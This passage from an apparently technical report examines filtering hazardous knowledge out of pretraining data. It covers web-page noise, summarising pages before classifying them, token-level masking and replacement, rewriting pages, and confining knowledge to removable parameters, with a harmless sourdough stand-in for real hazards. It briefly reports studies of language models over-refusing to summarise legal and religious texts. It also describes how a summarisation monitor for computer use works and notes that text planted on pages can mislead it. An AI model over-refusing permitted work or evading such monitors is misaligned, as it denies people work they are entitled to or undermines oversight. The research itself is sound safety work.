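A classifier can also learn from noise during training. If most of the hazardous examples come from one baking site, most will contain that site's menu of "Breads, Cakes, Garden, Shop", and the classifier may treat those words as evidence of a hazard.

Yi, Liu and Li (2003), in *Eliminating Noisy Information in Web Pages for Data Mining*, measured this effect directly, using product categories instead of hazards. They collected pages about notebooks, cameras, mobile phones, printers and televisions from five commercial sites, including Amazon and CNet. They trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which works from word frequencies, to tell two categories apart, first with the original pages and then with the noise removed. They identified the noise by comparing the layout and wording of 500 pages from each site.

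| Source of the training pages | Test pages | F1 with noise | F1 after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both categories from the same site | Other sites | 0.918 | 0.989 |
| Each category from a different site | Other sites | 0.763 | 0.968 |
| Each category from a different site | All sites, including those two | 0.596 | 0.944 |

The classifier could largely discount a site's menus when both categories came from that site, because the menus appeared in both. But the menus misled it when the categories came from different sites. For example, if the training pages about cameras came from Amazon and those about notebooks came from CNet, a new notebook page from Amazon would share its subject with the notebook group but its menus with the camera group. With this noise left in, accuracy on the hardest test was 62.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

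Partial cleaning gave only part of the benefit. An older method that often left noise in the text reached an F1 of 0.831 on the hardest test, well short of 0.944. This matters for web corpora because extractors also leave some noise in them.

The experiment is old, and its shopping pages were unusually noisy. An encoder might do better than Naive Bayes but could still pick up misleading clues of this kind. The training set in *Deep Ignorance* may contain one, because web pages made up about 10% of the examples with proxy knowledge and 41% of the harmless ones. Most of the other proxy examples were rewritten papers, which would have no website menus. A classifier trained on this set could learn that menu text suggests a harmless page, and so miss noisy hazardous pages. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is easy to test.

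It is clear how leftover page text can change a hazard classifier's score, but not by how much. The direct measurements above come from work on product categories and quality filters, and the figures for dilution and truncation of hazardous pages are arithmetic on invented examples. A developer therefore needs to measure the effect on the actual filter.

### Scoring a page with and without its noise

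The simplest check is to score each labelled test page twice, once as extracted and once with only its main content. People should mark the main content, at least for a sample, because an automatic cleaner might delete a hazardous table along with the menus.

Counting the pages that change in each direction is important because recall shows only the net change. Suppose a filter flags 160 of 200 hazardous test pages without noise and 140 with it, so recall falls from 80% to 70%. The filter might have missed 20 pages that it flagged before, or it might have missed 25 and flagged 5 new ones only because of their menus. A change to the site's sidebar could make the filter miss those five.

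Adding noise deliberately can show which mechanism is responsible. The developer takes a set of clean hazardous and harmless pages and wraps each one in the same menu text, changing one thing at a time:

| Change | What it tests for |
|---|---|
| Increase a neutral menu from 0 to 300 to 900 words | Dilution, if scores fall steadily |
| Move the same menu from the end to the start | Truncation, if scores change sharply |
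| Swap a few menu words for listed terms | False triggers, if harmless pages rise above the threshold |
| Use menus from sites in the training data | Learned menu words, if these move scores more than unfamiliar menus do |

Extractors can remove menus, boilerplate and advertising, but they can also delete a page's main content. In *Web2Text*, Vogels, Ganea and Eickhoff (2018) ran searches over 733 million web pages, using the raw text and then the output of seven extraction methods. With one common ranking method, 31.6% of the top ten results were relevant on raw text and 36.1% with the best extractor. Four of the seven did worse than the raw text. The worst, at 27.9%, kept very little noise but found only about a third of the main content in a separate test. Search is a different task from hazard filtering, but a scorer also can't find a hazardous passage that the extractor has deleted.

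### Grouping flagged pages by site

Sites rarely share templates, so sorting flagged pages by site is a quick way to find repeated errors. If the filter flags nearly every page on a site, either the site is devoted to the hazard or its template is causing false positives. Reading three or four of the pages will usually show which.

The developer can then look for text the pages share. One of Gibson and colleagues' methods slides a 32-character window over 200 pages from a site and records any string that occurs at least ten times. A faster version, which checks only a sample of the strings, took about 0.6 seconds per site on an early-2000s processor, so running it on the most heavily flagged sites would take little computation.

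Other systems require more repetition before they remove text. *Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (2026) describes a tool that removes blocks of text found on more than, for example, 50% of a university's admissions pages. A threshold that high would miss a menu used in only one section of a site, while a low one finds more menus but also removes stock phrases.

Repeated text can be harmful. Gibson and colleagues note that paragraphs in the middle of a page are quite often part of a template. A baking site, for example, might put a box with complete feeding instructions on every recipe. The developer should therefore read each repeated block before deleting it, and can then apply the same decision across the whole site.

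The method fails for sites with only one or two pages in the corpus, because there are too few pages to compare. It also gives little information about hazardous pages the filter missed, because it starts from flagged pages. To find a template that causes the filter to miss hazardous pages, the developer can apply the same grouping to the labelled pages that the filter missed.

### Finding the words that drive a score

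A keyword filter only has to save the terms it matched and their positions. If all the matches on the knitting page are in its last 30 words, the sidebar is the likely cause. Position is a useful clue because 89% of the words that ReScraper's extraction removed came before or after the article, but it won't identify an advertisement between two paragraphs.

With fastText, the developer can list the words that contribute most to a page's score. Words such as "levain" and "feed" at the top of the list suggest that the classifier is responding to the page's subject. If "Garden" and "Shop" come first, the classifier has learned the site's menu, and the developer needs to train it on both hazardous and harmless pages from the same sites.

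An encoder doesn't give each word a fixed contribution to the score, so the developer has to delete one block of text at a time and score the page again. If the knitting page scores 0.62 in full and 0.04 without its sidebar, the sidebar caused the high score. This takes one extra run per block, which is practical for a few hundred puzzling pages but not for a corpus. It can also miss a cause that appears twice. If both the sidebar and the footer link to the sourdough article, deleting either one may leave the score almost unchanged. Deleting all the suspected noise together as well can catch these cases.

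## Summarising a page before classifying it

A developer could summarise the main subject of every page in the corpus and classify the summaries, instead of looking for noise page by page. A summary of the knitting page would be about socks and would probably leave out the sourdough headlines in the sidebar. The summary is used only for scoring, and if it scores low, the full page stays in the corpus, so the model trains on text that the classifier never processed.

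An extractive summariser copies selected sentences from the page. It takes little computation and can't add anything new. An abstractive summariser, today usually a language model, writes new sentences. It can condense a scattered procedure into one line, such as "explains how to revive a dried-out starter", but it can also introduce errors.

### A test on 153,019 directory pages

Researchers had already used summaries to classify plain documents. In *Web-page Classification through Summarization*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2004) applied the idea to web pages, where they expected advertising and navigation bars to make it harder for a classifier to identify a page's subject. They used 153,019 pages from LookSmart, a web directory whose editors categorised each page and wrote a short description of it. The pages fell into 64 categories, which ranged in size from 52 to 17,473 pages.

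They tried four extractive methods:

- Luhn's method, from 1958, looks for clusters of significant words. It takes a stretch of a sentence that begins and ends with such words, squares the number of them and divides by the length of the stretch. If "feed", "starter" and "flour" are significant, "feed the starter equal weights of flour" scores 3² ÷ 7, or about 1.3. Shen and colleagues drew up a separate list of significant words for each category.
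- Latent semantic analysis (LSA) finds the combinations of words that recur most strongly in a page, then picks the sentences that best match them.
- The content-body method divides the page into blocks by its layout and links blocks with similar wording. It keeps the block with the most links and every block linked to it.
- The supervised method learns from examples which sentences resemble the editors' descriptions. Its clues include a sentence's position, its similarity to the title and its font size.

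A combined version added up the four scores for each sentence and kept the highest-scoring sentences. The researchers then trained two classifiers on each version of the pages, naive Bayes and a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary that best separates two groups of examples. These are the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Text given to the classifier | SVM | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
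| Full text | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| Title only | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| Metadata only | 42.8 | 42.7 |
| Luhn's method | 69.3 | 69.8 |
| LSA | 71.0 | 68.1 |
| Content body | 70.3 | 69.2 |
| Supervised method | 68.3 | 67.3 |
| Combined summary | 72.6 | 71.8 |
| Editor's description | 73.7 | 73.0 |

The combined summaries did almost as well as the editors' descriptions. The descriptions may have had an advantage, since the editors worked for the directory whose categories the classifiers had to predict.

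Much of the improvement probably came from removing noise. The researchers produced the full text by stripping out only the HTML tags, which left menus and advertising in place. The content-body method is in effect an extractor, and with the SVM it accounted for 5.2 of the 7.5 points that the combined summary gained. A developer who already has a good extractor would probably gain less from summarising, perhaps two or three points on a similar task.

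The length of the summary also mattered. With naive Bayes, the scores changed as follows:

| Share of text kept | Luhn | LSA | Supervised | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.1 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 66.9 |
| 20% | 69.8 | 67.0 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
| 30% | 67.4 | 68.1 | 64.8 | 71.8 |
| 50% | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 67.1 |

When the summaries kept half the text, LSA and the supervised method scored below the full-text score of 63.6, though LSA's shortfall is within the variation between test runs. Shen and colleagues suggest that the longer summaries include noise that shorter ones leave out.

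The researchers also looked at 100 pages that the classifier got wrong from the full text but right from every kind of summary. These pages were nearly three times as large as a random sample of test pages (31.2k on average, compared with 10.9k), which suggests that summaries help most when a page's subject is buried in a lot of other text. They did not examine pages that the classifier got right from the full text but wrong from the summaries. Anyone developing a hazard filter would need to see those pages, because they could include hazards that summarising hides.

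### Shorter text also helped language models

Twenty years later, Hosseini, Castro and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Solutions For An Intriguing Failure of LLMs*, found a similar pattern with language models. They asked five models, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to sort long news documents by topic. The models received either the full text or seven sentences from it. Average accuracy was:

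| Text in the prompt | 20 Newsgroups (20 topics) | BBC News (5 topics) |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 35.2% | 54.0% |
| Full text followed by a summary | 38.2% | 53.7% |
| Extractive summary | 39.4% | 59.8% |
| First seven sentences | 39.1% | 64.5% |
| Seven random sentences | 37.6% | 57.6% |

Even random sentences worked better than the full text, so much of the gain came from shortening the input rather than choosing the right sentences. The first seven sentences worked best for BBC articles, probably because the subject of a news story tends to appear at the start.

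The models are old, and newer ones may handle long documents better. Hosseini and colleagues also limit their recommendation to tasks that need a general understanding of a text, whereas finding one dangerous paragraph in a long page needs a detailed one.

### How a summary loses a hazardous passage

In both studies, the correct label described what the whole document was about. A good summary for that purpose leaves out digressions, but a hazardous passage may be a digression. Suppose 120 of the 2,000 words in the Lisbon travel diary explain how to revive a sourdough starter. That is 6% of the page, so a 100-word summary that covered each subject in proportion to its length would have six words about the starter.

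Six words are enough for "and how to revive a starter", which shows that the page mentions the subject but not whether it gives a complete method. A severity scale like the one in the sourdough guideline depends on that difference. In practice the summary may not mention starters at all, because the summariser is asked for the main subject, not to divide the words in proportion to the page's content.

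Extractive summaries have the same problem. If the diary has 100 sentences, six of them about the starter, a summary of 20 sentences chosen at random would miss all six about a quarter of the time. The methods that Shen and colleagues tested would probably miss them more often. LSA favours the page's strongest word patterns, which here concern Lisbon, and the content-body method could discard a box about starters because its wording has little in common with the rest of the diary.

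Their results can't show how often this happens, because a good overall score can hide failures on rare kinds of page. The smallest category contained only 0.03% of the pages, and a hazard may be at least that rare in a web corpus.

Language models also tend to drop a text's details before its subject. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 13 models on scientific texts and meeting transcripts, asking for summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The researchers wrote questions a summary might answer, then checked how much of each answer remained at each length. For abstracts of medical trials, even 10-word summaries usually covered the focus of the study and the condition treated. Technical points such as the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more.

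The abstracts averaged only 290 words, yet GPT-4o's 200-word summaries contained 81% of the information in the answers, and Llama 3.1's contained 71%. A summary of a web page usually has to leave out far more.

However, the summaries did not always drop rare content. Only 26% of the abstracts reported adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered them fairly consistently. This is only mildly reassuring, because adverse effects are an expected part of a medical trial, unlike a sourdough method in a travel diary. The models' ratings of what was important also did not match what they kept, so a developer should inspect the summaries instead of asking the model what it would include.

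Medical records are a harder test because they are long and a single line can matter. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five invented statements. In the paper's own study, Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised 25 hospital stays. Two clinicians checked the ten most likely omissions in each summary, and at least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as clinically meaningful. The records in the wider study averaged about 580 sentences, so these summaries condensed much more text than a typical web page contains.

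### Existing systems summarise conversations

No one appears to have published a test of whether summarising web pages first helps a filter find hazardous passages. The closest systems in use process conversations with AI models. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to study how people use its models. A language model writes a short answer to a question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted help with, and the tool groups similar answers. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, the tool identified the right broad category 94% of the time, which again measures how well it captures the main subject.

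*Urania* (2025), a system with stronger privacy guarantees, includes a prompt containing a conversation's summary and instructions for a model to choose keywords from a fixed list, or "NA" if none fits. The model can't choose the keyword for a subject that the summary leaves out.

A list of topics built from summaries can also miss subjects that the summaries omit. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) describes TnT-LLM, which groups summaries by similarity, samples each group in turn and has a language model draft and revise a set of categories. Sampling in turn gives small groups a fair chance of representation, but omitted subjects can't form a group.

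*propella-1* (2026) provides category labels and brief text descriptions for more than three billion documents, including web pages. Its developers warn that the safety labels are no substitute for dedicated moderation and should be one signal among several. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* has no summarising step.

Anthropic's monitoring of computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, comes closest to summarising for hazards. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model reduces each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, to a few hundred. A second step summarises many of these summaries together, usually for a single user, to reveal patterns such as click farms, where each click looks harmless on its own. The prompt defines tiers of harm with examples and includes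 an instruction to watch for other harmful behaviour. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which the written specification did not explicitly cover.

Anthropic's reviewers compared the summaries of individual interactions with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These figures are encouraging, but they include summaries with minor faults. They may also apply less well to web pages, because a computer-use session usually has a purpose that the summariser can report. A summary of a travel diary's purpose could leave out its one hazardous paragraph about starters.

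### Three ways to keep the passage

A developer can ask the summariser to report any listed hazard, however briefly the page covers it. For the sourdough filter, the prompt might ask for the page's main subject, then for any instructions on starting, feeding, storing or reviving a starter, with "none" as an allowed answer. This should help with the Lisbon diary, but the filter then relies on the summariser to detect hazards. If the summariser misses the passage, the classifier can't correct the mistake.

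Focused summaries can also make a page look worse than it is. *Efficient Scientific Full Text Classification* (2025) tested ways of selecting evidence from research papers before a model rated the environmental harm done by an invasive species. Llama tended to give higher ratings when it read the selected evidence than when it read the full papers, and its results did not improve. A BERT classifier did not have this problem because it was trained on the selected text. A hazard classifier that scores summaries should likewise be trained on summaries, and it will need its own threshold.

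In a safer version of this remedy, the summariser copies out the suspicious sentences. An ordinary program can check that they appear on the page, and the classifier can then score them with the surrounding paragraph. Luhn's method could select sentences with much less computation. Given a single list of words drawn from hazardous pages, it would pick the sentences most like those pages instead of those most typical of the page being summarised. Like a blocklist, it would still miss a hazardous procedure described in plain language.

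The second remedy is to summarise each chunk. With four 500-word chunks, if the sourdough passage fell entirely within one, it would make up 24% of that chunk, and about 24 words of a proportional 100-word summary would cover it. The developer should score the four summaries separately and use the highest score. Combining them into one 100-word summary would again leave only about six words on the passage.

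*An Evaluation of Large Language Models on Text Summarization Tasks* (2025) found that summarising in chunks brought summaries closer to human-written ones for some older models, such as Llama 2 70B, but made little difference or slightly worsened the results for others. It also took more computation. Closeness to a human summary is a poor guide here, because a person summarising the diary might also leave out the starter.

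The third remedy is to score the summary and the full text and use the higher score, much as Maini and colleagues used the higher score from two different classifiers. Scoring the summary could catch a how-to guide when menus have diluted its full-text score, and scoring the full text could catch the passage in the diary if the summary omits it. The two scores should come from separate runs, since adding a summary to the full text in one prompt barely helped the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested. The full text also needs scoring in chunks so that averaging doesn't hide the passage.

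| Method | How much of the 120-word passage the classifier gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-word summary | About 6 words, or none | Omits digressions |
| Summary that must report listed hazards | A mention, or the sentences themselves | Fails if the summariser overlooks the passage |
| A 100-word summary of each chunk | About 24 words | May omit quantities and steps |
| Summary, plus full text in chunks | All 120 words | Adds the false positives of both scorers |

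Only the last method guarantees that the classifier processes the whole passage, because it includes the full text. The summary gives the classifier a second chance to flag a page, but a page flagged on its full text should always stay flagged, even if its summary scores low.

Research on legal tasks gives some support for using summaries in this limited way. *Parthenon Law* (2026) tested an AI agent on questions about large sets of documents, with and without a summary of each document. The summaries did not improve performance overall. Performance fell most on tasks that required specific facts, because the agent relied on the summaries instead of using them to find the relevant passages in the originals.

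### What summarising costs

A language model has to process the whole page to summarise it, so it could instead label the page directly and output one token rather than a hundred words. Summarising first saves computation only if the summariser is a simple extractive program or if several later steps can reuse the summary. Hosseini and colleagues cut the cost of using their models by up to 93%, but they made their summaries with a simple sentence-ranking program.

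Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation, including the grouping. At that rate, processing the 97 billion documents that Reflection AI had after exact deduplication would cost about $47 million. Processing the roughly 35 million documents that the blocklist flagged in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $17,000. These figures are rough because web pages differ in length from conversations and prices change, but the difference shows why a developer would probably summarise only pages that another filter had already flagged.

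Checking the summaries for omissions costs far more. Lin and colleagues' tool takes about 18 seconds and between $0.03 and $0.13 per summary. Even at the lower price, checking 35 million summaries would cost about $1 million. The tool ranks the sentences in the original record by importance and checks whether the summary covers the top 100. A similar tool for hazards would have to rank them by how hazardous they are. A developer who could do that reliably could filter on the ranking and skip the summary.

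### Invented content and refusals

Summarisers appear to invent content less often than they omit it, though the difference is sometimes small. Lin and colleagues cite another evaluation in which 47% of GPT-4's emergency-department summaries had omissions and 42% contained invented content. An invented hazard could lead the filter to remove a harmless page, and an invented reassurance, such as "mentions starters but gives no method", could lead it to keep a hazardous one. People can also put text on a page to mislead the summariser. Sumers and colleagues keep their exact prompt secret to make such attacks harder.

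A summariser may also refuse to process the pages that matter most. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, asked five open models to summarise passages from Swiss criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offences:

| Model | Refused to summarise | Added a warning or caveat |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 0.0% |
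| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 3.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If Llama refused to summarise 7.2% of hazardous web pages, those pages would have an apology in place of a summary, though the refusal rate for weapons knowledge could be quite different. A classifier would probably give the apology a low score, and the page would stay in the corpus. Warnings can cause the opposite error, because a warning that the material is disturbing could raise the score of a harmless news report.

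How often a model refuses can depend on the task and the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). In *COVER*, Sullutrone, Vigliermo and colleagues (2025) gave 13 older models religious texts that a safety classifier had marked as unsafe. With no system prompt, Llama 2 refused 11% of requests for a summary but only 1% of questions about the texts. One Llama 3 model refused no texts when asked to extract keywords, but refused all of them once the researchers added a system prompt that stressed ethics. The researchers counted a text as refused if any of five attempts failed, which can make the rates higher than they would be for single requests. Asking directly whether a page contains a listed hazard may therefore produce fewer refusals than asking for a summary, as well as using less computation.

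The pipeline has to record refusals to summarise separately instead of scoring them as text. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), a study of how models respond to harmful requests, the Claude model that labelled the responses declined 34 of 800 items. The service returned a code for each refusal, so the researchers could find those items and label them by hand. Only three of the 34 contained harmful help. A refusal is a reason to check a page again, but not enough evidence to remove it. A developer can send the page to the full-text classifier or retry the request, since Wuhrmann and colleagues found that the same prompt sometimes gets a refusal and sometimes an answer.

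## Removing whole pages, passages or single tokens

Most of the filters described so far either keep or delete a whole page, and both choices do some damage when the page is mixed. Deleting the Lisbon travel diary to remove its 120 words on reviving a sourdough starter also removes 1,880 useful words, while keeping it leaves the complete method in the corpus. A developer can instead cut the passage, leave chosen words out of the training loss, replace those words, or rewrite the page.

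### Five treatments of one page

How much useful text a cut removes depends on the size of the pieces the classifier scores. If it scores 500-word chunks and the sourdough passage falls within one, cutting that chunk also removes 380 useful words. Cutting line by line is more precise, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a language model paper, already uses it to remove advertisements and menus. But a line classifier may keep a line such as "Repeat this every twelve hours" because, on its own, it doesn't look like part of a sourdough method.

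*Loss masking* leaves the page intact, but the training program ignores the flagged tokens when it adds up the loss that training tries to reduce:

L = −(m₁ ln p₁ + m₂ ln p₂ + … + m_N ln p_N)

Here *m* is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, and *p* is again the probability of the correct token. If "feed" and "starter" are flagged in "feed the starter before the market opens", the model isn't trained to predict them there. It still processes both words when it predicts "market", so it can learn something about them.

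*Token replacement* swaps each flagged token for a placeholder and masks the loss at that position. The model never processes the flagged token, but the sentence it reads is missing words.

Suppose a token classifier flags 90% of the words in the sourdough passage and 1% of the rest. The treatments then compare as follows:

| Treatment | Hazardous words removed | Hazardous words kept | Useful words lost | Useful words kept |
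|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the page | 120 | 0 | 1,880 | 0 |
| Cut the 500-word chunk | 120 | 0 | 380 | 1,500 |
| Cut exactly the passage | 120 | 0 | 0 | 1,880 |
| Mask flagged tokens | 108 from the loss, none from the context | 12 in the loss, 120 in the context | 19 from the loss | 1,861 in the loss |
| Replace flagged tokens | 108 | 12 | 19 | 1,861 |
| Rewrite the page | Depends on the rewrite | Up to the whole method, in new words | Depends on the rewrite | Depends on the rewrite |

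The number of words a filter misses is only a rough measure of the danger. Twelve missed words can preserve much of a method if they give the weights of flour and water and the feeding times, rather than being words like "then" and "kitchen", which teach nothing.

### Labelling single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous content to test masking and replacement. They wanted models that lacked medical knowledge but kept knowledge of neighbouring subjects, especially biology. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments and virology, but not psychology, public health or pregnancy. They pretrained the models on FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb.

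Mixed pages were common there. According to the token classifier, 23% of documents had no medical tokens, 37% were more than a tenth medical, and the other 40% had some medical text but only a tenth or less. A separate document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half of the tokens in those were medical, so deleting them would remove as much other text as medical text.

Labelling millions of tokens by hand would take far too long, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a smaller network that learns to rebuild this list from a large set of features, with only a few active at once. This restriction tends to make each feature respond to one recognisable thing, such as drug names. The labelling went as follows:

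1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 features, made for Google's open model Gemma 2 9B.
2. Claude 3.5 Haiku described what each feature responded to, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the description was medical. After they discarded features with unreliable descriptions, 600 medical ones remained.
3. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, meaning four standard deviations above average.
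4. They added any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until the labels stopped changing.

Requiring two features helps exclude biochemistry terms that activate one broad health feature. The last step extends a label from "catheter" to "insert the catheter". Rathi and Radford chose the cut-offs mostly by inspecting the results, and some noise remained in the labels.

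Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers trained a small classifier to predict the labels. It combines two language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of "virus" to determine whether the text is about disease or computers. The researchers pretrained both models on an equal mix of medical papers and educational web pages, then used 8.2 million labelled tokens to fit a simple formula that turns the models' output into a score for each token.

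The final 224-million-parameter classifier had an F1 of 0.894 on web pages. ModernBERT-Large, a larger general-purpose encoder, reached 0.812 with the same kind of formula. Both scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, and a doctor might disagree with those labels.

### Token filtering against document filtering

To compare token filtering with document filtering, Rathi and Radford trained models with 521 million parameters on corpora with 3% to 50% of the tokens filtered out. When both methods gave the same loss on medical papers, token filtering gave a lower loss on biology papers, which means it removed as much medicine but less biology.

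Token filtering and document filtering both brought the largest models, which had 1.8 billion parameters, close to chance on two medical exam benchmarks. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. The methods differed more on free-text answers to common health questions, where token-filtered models were correct roughly a tenth to a twentieth as often as the unfiltered model. When asked how adults get botulism, the model trained with masking gave bullying and social media as causes. Document filtering had a milder effect on these answers.

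A filtered model may also need to refuse questions about the missing subject. After the same refusal training, the model trained with token replacement refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that, to refuse correctly, a token-filtered model only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. But their token-filtered models were worse than the others at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers, so a developer could not easily set different rules for two filtered subjects.

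### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

The best-known number from the study comes from converting loss into compute. Rathi and Radford trained unfiltered models of several sizes and plotted their loss on medical text against the compute used to train them. For each filtered model, they read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

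At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for token replacement. This means the model trained with token replacement predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute.

The figure of 7,000 can be converted to a model size because Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the parameters, so compute grew with the square of the parameter count. On medical text, the token-filtered model performed like an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters (1.8 billion divided by 84, the approximate square root of 7,000), and the document-filtered model performed like one with about 330 million. The smallest model in the main series had 61 million parameters, so they probably got the figure of 7,000 by extending the plotted line beyond the sizes they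 trained.

To test how hard it is to put the knowledge back, which the slowdown does not measure, Glarou and Jaggi repeated the comparison with models of up to 1 billion parameters and then trained them further on medical papers. At the largest size, the document-filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one on such papers after 100,000 tokens. The token-filtered model took 230,000, roughly the length of two novels. Rathi and Radford found a wider gap at 1.8 billion parameters, where token replacement needed nearly nine times as many tokens as document filtering. Token filtering held up better in both studies, but 230,000 tokens of further training is a small obstacle for anyone who has the weights.

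Glarou and Jaggi's results also give less support to the idea that token filtering is more selective than document filtering. In their largest models, token filtering raised the loss on medical answers by 3.04 and on biology answers by 1.01, while the increases with document filtering were 1.27 and 0.44. Token filtering therefore did more damage to both subjects, by about the same factor. However, Glarou and Jaggi did not adjust the two filters to remove equal amounts of medical knowledge, so this is a weaker test of selectivity than Rathi and Radford's.

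### Wrong labels and larger models

Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random to see how much labelling errors matter. The classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder on 11% of tokens, and flipping one label in ten would raise that to about 19%. The first added errors did the most harm, and further errors did less and less.

A real classifier's errors are less evenly spread than random flips, which leave scattered words from many passages. A classifier trained without forum posts may miss every word of a post, including the whole method it describes.

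A lower threshold can partly make up for a poor classifier. It removes nearly all of the target text along with much other text, but Rathi and Radford found that larger models could learn the other subjects from what was left. The most aggressive filters still made models worse at everything.

They also found that a developer may not need token labels to train a token classifier. When they gave each token the label of its whole sentence or document, the filters were only slightly worse, though the gap grew in larger models. A token classifier trained on labels from a weak 13-million-parameter teacher model outperformed that teacher, while a document classifier trained the same way did worse than its teacher. This is useful for a weapons filter because experts can label a few thousand passages but not millions of tokens.

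Filtering became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend up to 5 billion parameters when they left out whole specialist datasets. They suggest that small models improve mainly by learning general language, which they can still learn from a filtered corpus, while larger models gain more from specialist text. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

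### Rewriting the page

Maini and colleagues rewrote many of their flagged pages. They had the language model Llama-3.1-8B rewrite pages that scored 1 to 3 on the SafeLM severity scale to explain the harm and its context, in formats such as podcasts and classroom lessons. They turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then had the model turn those conversations into articles on ethics.

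One original is a web page showing a postcard of a lynching, with image counts and a prompt to sign in and comment. The rewritten version is a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. It removes the page noise, but the published part of the conversation also leaves out the town and the year.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then trained them further on school mathematics, which tends to wear refusals away. The share of harmful requests that still succeeded was:

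| Pretraining text | Successful harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusal conversations added as well | 25.1% |
| Articles on ethics added as well | 20.0% |

They also tried keeping unsafe text and inserting a warning token throughout it, so that the finished model could avoid continuations likely to lead to that token. This lowered the rate to about 8%. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related approach that adds written reflections to selected documents.

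Maini and colleagues read the rise from 38.8% to 43.8% as evidence against deleting pages, arguing that a model trained only on safe text has never learned how to respond to unsafe text. But the test measures willingness to help more than ability. A model that lacks a weapons method may agree to explain it and then give a useless answer, like the one about botulism. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours, which fits the difference between these results and Rathi and Radford's.

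For weapons knowledge, the main objection to rewriting is that the new page may still teach the method. Maini and colleagues write that their approach "preserves the underlying information", which is desirable for the history of an atrocity but not for a laboratory procedure. A rewritten sourdough page might warn that neglected starters go mouldy and still give the weights of flour and water. *Deep Ignorance* even used rewritten papers as examples of hazardous text, because the rewriting had kept the knowledge.

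Rewriting a hazardous page for quality could make its instructions clearer. *DataOrchestra* (2026), a system for cleaning pretraining text, prompts a model to remove noise, preserve all data and results, and spell out reasoning that the original left implicit. A prompt for hazard filtering would instead have to tell the model to remove every step and quantity, and the developer would then need to score the new text. Cutting the hazardous passage achieves much the same with less computation and can't introduce invented content.

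### Confining knowledge to removable parameters

All of these treatments fail if the classifier misses the passage. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to make missed passages matter less by reserving a small part of the model for the unwanted knowledge and deleting that part after training. They trained on three groups of text:

| Text | Parameters that training changes |
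|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | Only the reserved ones |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Only the others, with the reserved ones switched off |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | All of them |

Once the reserved parameters specialise in the target subject, unlabelled text on that subject in the uncertain group mostly changes those parameters too. The method relies on this, because deleting the parameters then also removes much of what the model learned from passages the classifier missed.

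Shilov and colleagues first tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so in effect less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the model. With ordinary filtering, the model would have learned from all the unlabelled text. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though these are tiny models.

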